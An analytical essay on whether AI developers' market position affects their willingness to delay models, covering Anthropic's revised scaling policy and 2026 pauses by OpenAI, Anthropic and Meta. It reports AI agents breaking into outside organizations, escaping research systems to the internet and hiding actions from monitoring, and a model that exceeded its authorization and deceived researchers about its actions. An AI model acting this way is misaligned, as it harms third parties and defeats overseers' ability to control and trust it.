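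Anthropic dropped this requirement when it rewrote the rules in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company must delay a "highly capable" model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

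Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Claude was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August, so the commitment probably didn't apply to any of Anthropic's models yet.

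Even when it does apply, it may not require a long delay. Suppose Anthropic considers a lead of at least three months significant. With a six-month lead, it would have to wait up to three months while its competitors caught up. With a four-month lead, it would have to wait one month at most, and with a two-month lead it wouldn't have to wait at all, however dangerous the model was. Developers also keep their best models secret before release, so Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that it is ahead.

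Another rule could make Anthropic delay a model even when it has no lead over its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match their precautions before going ahead. This obligation doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless or secretive. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that it could adopt as cheaply as its competitor did, but it doesn't promise to delay a model to do so.

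### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that a company that pauses alone might make the world less safe. If others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and a more responsible company would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this hadn't happened yet. One executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

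Anthropic's announcement of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), lists more practical reasons. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once a model crossed a danger threshold, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial didn't settle whether the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments were also slow to act, and a single company couldn't provide some of the strongest safeguards. For example, a RAND report called protection against theft by the most capable states "currently not possible."

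The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, mention this as another justification for the change. But the new rules have a similar problem, because Anthropic's duty to delay now depends partly on whether it believes it is ahead, which gives it a reason to believe that it isn't.

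Anthropic kept the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, but withdrew promises about future safeguards that it expected to be much more expensive. A company would do the same if it captured only part of the benefit of safety work, or if it sincerely believed that falling behind would make a catastrophe more likely.

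### How firm the old promise was

The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that the promise had always been conditional. But the old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if competitors do the same or Anthropic is clearly ahead.

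Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. In the comments, he added that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation.

Several readers were unconvinced. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another said that people had made career decisions relying on the promise. A third complained that hardly anyone had mentioned how much Anthropic's leaders would gain from its share sale. The leaders did have a financial motive, but that doesn't show that the reasons they gave were insincere, and they would have had the same motive to weaken the policy whether Anthropic was large or small.

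In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments," but preferred that it break its promise openly. Williams and Freund similarly thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would pause. Their most persuasive criticism is that if a company thinks no developer can solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation.

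In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this was appropriate, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This leaves the decision to its managers.

The policy supports the view that managers are more willing to delay when they have a technical lead, but it contains nothing about revenue or market share. Anthropic was still the smaller of the two leading start-ups in 2025, so a larger Anthropic might have kept its promise. But the reason Anthropic gave was that competitors could overtake it, and competitors can also overtake a company with most of the revenue.

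### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On July 28 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might need to pace AI development, according to Forkast.

OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to discover unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. It delayed the model and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. It paused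 again in September and canceled a release.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Training continued on a smaller scale with stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until August 28 | The run restarted, but some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
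| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet in September | 11 days, until October 1 | Both resumed, with internet access blocked |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model exceeded its instructions and tried to deceive researchers | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |

During the August pause, OpenAI put its largest training runs on hold but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It began releasing Astra in early September. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called the announcement "the case for safety by press release," according to tbreak, and asked whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight.

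But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company also held back its larger runs until it had met new requirements for safety and security. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training, so the pause seems to have made its research systems safer.

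Outsiders can't be sure how much OpenAI's security overhaul improved safety. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the flaws that affected its safeguards for released products, but they hadn't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

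### What the delays cost OpenAI

OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but didn't say how much they cost. Monitoring takes an extra 20 percent of computing power, but only for the work that OpenAI monitors this way, so its total computing bill rose by less than 20 percent.

The cost of the canceled release is easier to estimate roughly. If OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra on October 1, its customers waited almost seven weeks for a replacement. OpenAI was earning about $770 million a week in the third quarter. If the new model would have raised sales by 10 percent, which is only a guess, the delay cost about $540 million in revenue. That equals only about 5 percent of the company's operating loss for the quarter.

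OpenAI may have saved money by canceling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). But customers can't safely leave a model alone if it does things they didn't authorize. OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These are faults in the product as well as dangers to outsiders. A company with a small market share would also have good reason to fix them, because its customers could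 leave.

The pauses in training are a better test of whether OpenAI would delay its own work to protect outsiders, because the immediate danger was that its agents would attack other organizations. By October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. But it also faced government investigations and possible lawsuits, so it had selfish reasons to stop the attacks.

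When OpenAI made these decisions, it was unprofitable and had neither the highest revenue nor a secure technical lead, but it did have investors. Bloomberg reports that in November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after postponing its own share sale until the following year. An unprofitable company can evidently afford a few weeks' delay if investors will cover its losses, but we can't tell from this whether it could afford six months.

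### Anthropic and Meta slow down too

Anthropic also paused some work after disclosing that its models had breached three organizations. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). These steps mainly slowed its research. Its revenue kept growing quickly, so any effect on sales was too small to see.

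Later in the year, Anthropic delayed training its newest model over safety concerns, as Ortutay reported after the company's share sale in November. Mathur reported that its next model would not arrive until January. By then Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI and tens of billions of dollars in new cash.

These events fit the argument for dominance fairly well. Anthropic gave up a costly promise when it was the smaller company and delayed a model when it was the larger one. However, it had already suspended some training over the summer, after its own incidents, and by November it had new shareholders who could lose money in an accident. Its policy allowed it to pause without a lead, so the delay doesn't show that it thought it had one.

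In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had also delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge how much the delay cost. Meta isn't a leader in AI sales, but its large advertising profits meant it could wait for a new model without running short of money. This case suggests that profits from other businesses can help a company afford safety delays, as the argument for dominance expects market share to do.

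### Calls to slow down together

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a coordinated slowdown in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Altman agreed that developers should pace themselves and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right," according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg disagreed, citing Meta's own delay and implying that developers didn't need to slow down as a group.

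Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to accept evaluators without waiting for anyone else, probably because evaluators cost little and don't give competitors an advantage. A long delay would cost a lot and help competitors. An agreement between competitors to release fewer models could also break competition law unless the government approved it.

The White House accord that six companies signed at the end of September also required fairly little of them. Its internal controls, outside auditors and board committees could help a company find problems, but they don't limit how fast it trains or releases models. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment.

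Executives have a reason to exaggerate how little they can do alone, because doing so makes it easier to justify going ahead. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop important work for a few weeks while its competitors continue, but the executives could still be right about longer delays. A company will probably keep most of its customers during a two-week pause, but if it stops for a year, it could lose the lead and the investors that allowed it to stop.

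### Safety ratings and market position

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D.

Anthropic got the same grade as OpenAI with about a third of the revenue. Google had a far wider range of products than either and did slightly worse. Meta was much richer than Anthropic or OpenAI because of its advertising business, but it got a much lower grade. The two start-ups with the most AI revenue got the best grades, so the ratings don't rule out some effect of size, but they fit the view that a company's priorities matter more than its size.

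The experts relied heavily on what companies published or told them, so a company with good written policies could get a better grade than an equally careful but more secretive one. The December 2025 grades also came before Anthropic rewrote its policy and before the incidents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how the companies behaved when they had to choose between safety and speed.

### Too few companies to find the cause

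Anthropic's history seems to offer a better test, because it overtook OpenAI in revenue in less than a year. If its safety work changed over that time, market share might be the reason. But its models also became much better at hacking, some of them broke into other organizations, the company prepared to go public, and Congress began to consider new rules. Any of these could have made Anthropic more careful.

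Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't help much, because both had incidents in July and both paused some of their work over the summer. Their histories also differ, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. If Anthropic turned out to be more careful, that might have more to do with its founders than its revenue. Researchers studying airlines could compare each company with itself over many years, but the leading AI developers have made only a handful of these decisions, nearly all in the second half of 2026.

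We also hear only about the delays that companies announce. A developer that quietly spends an extra month testing a model may look less careful than one that releases a dangerous model late and publishes a post about it. Small developers get less attention, so their delays are easier to miss.

A developer that gained a long technical lead, had no recent accident and still delayed a profitable model would provide better evidence. Anthropic's policy could eventually provide a clearer test. If the company delays a highly capable model because it is ahead, and resumes work when a competitor catches up, its lead will have made the delay possible, whatever its market share.
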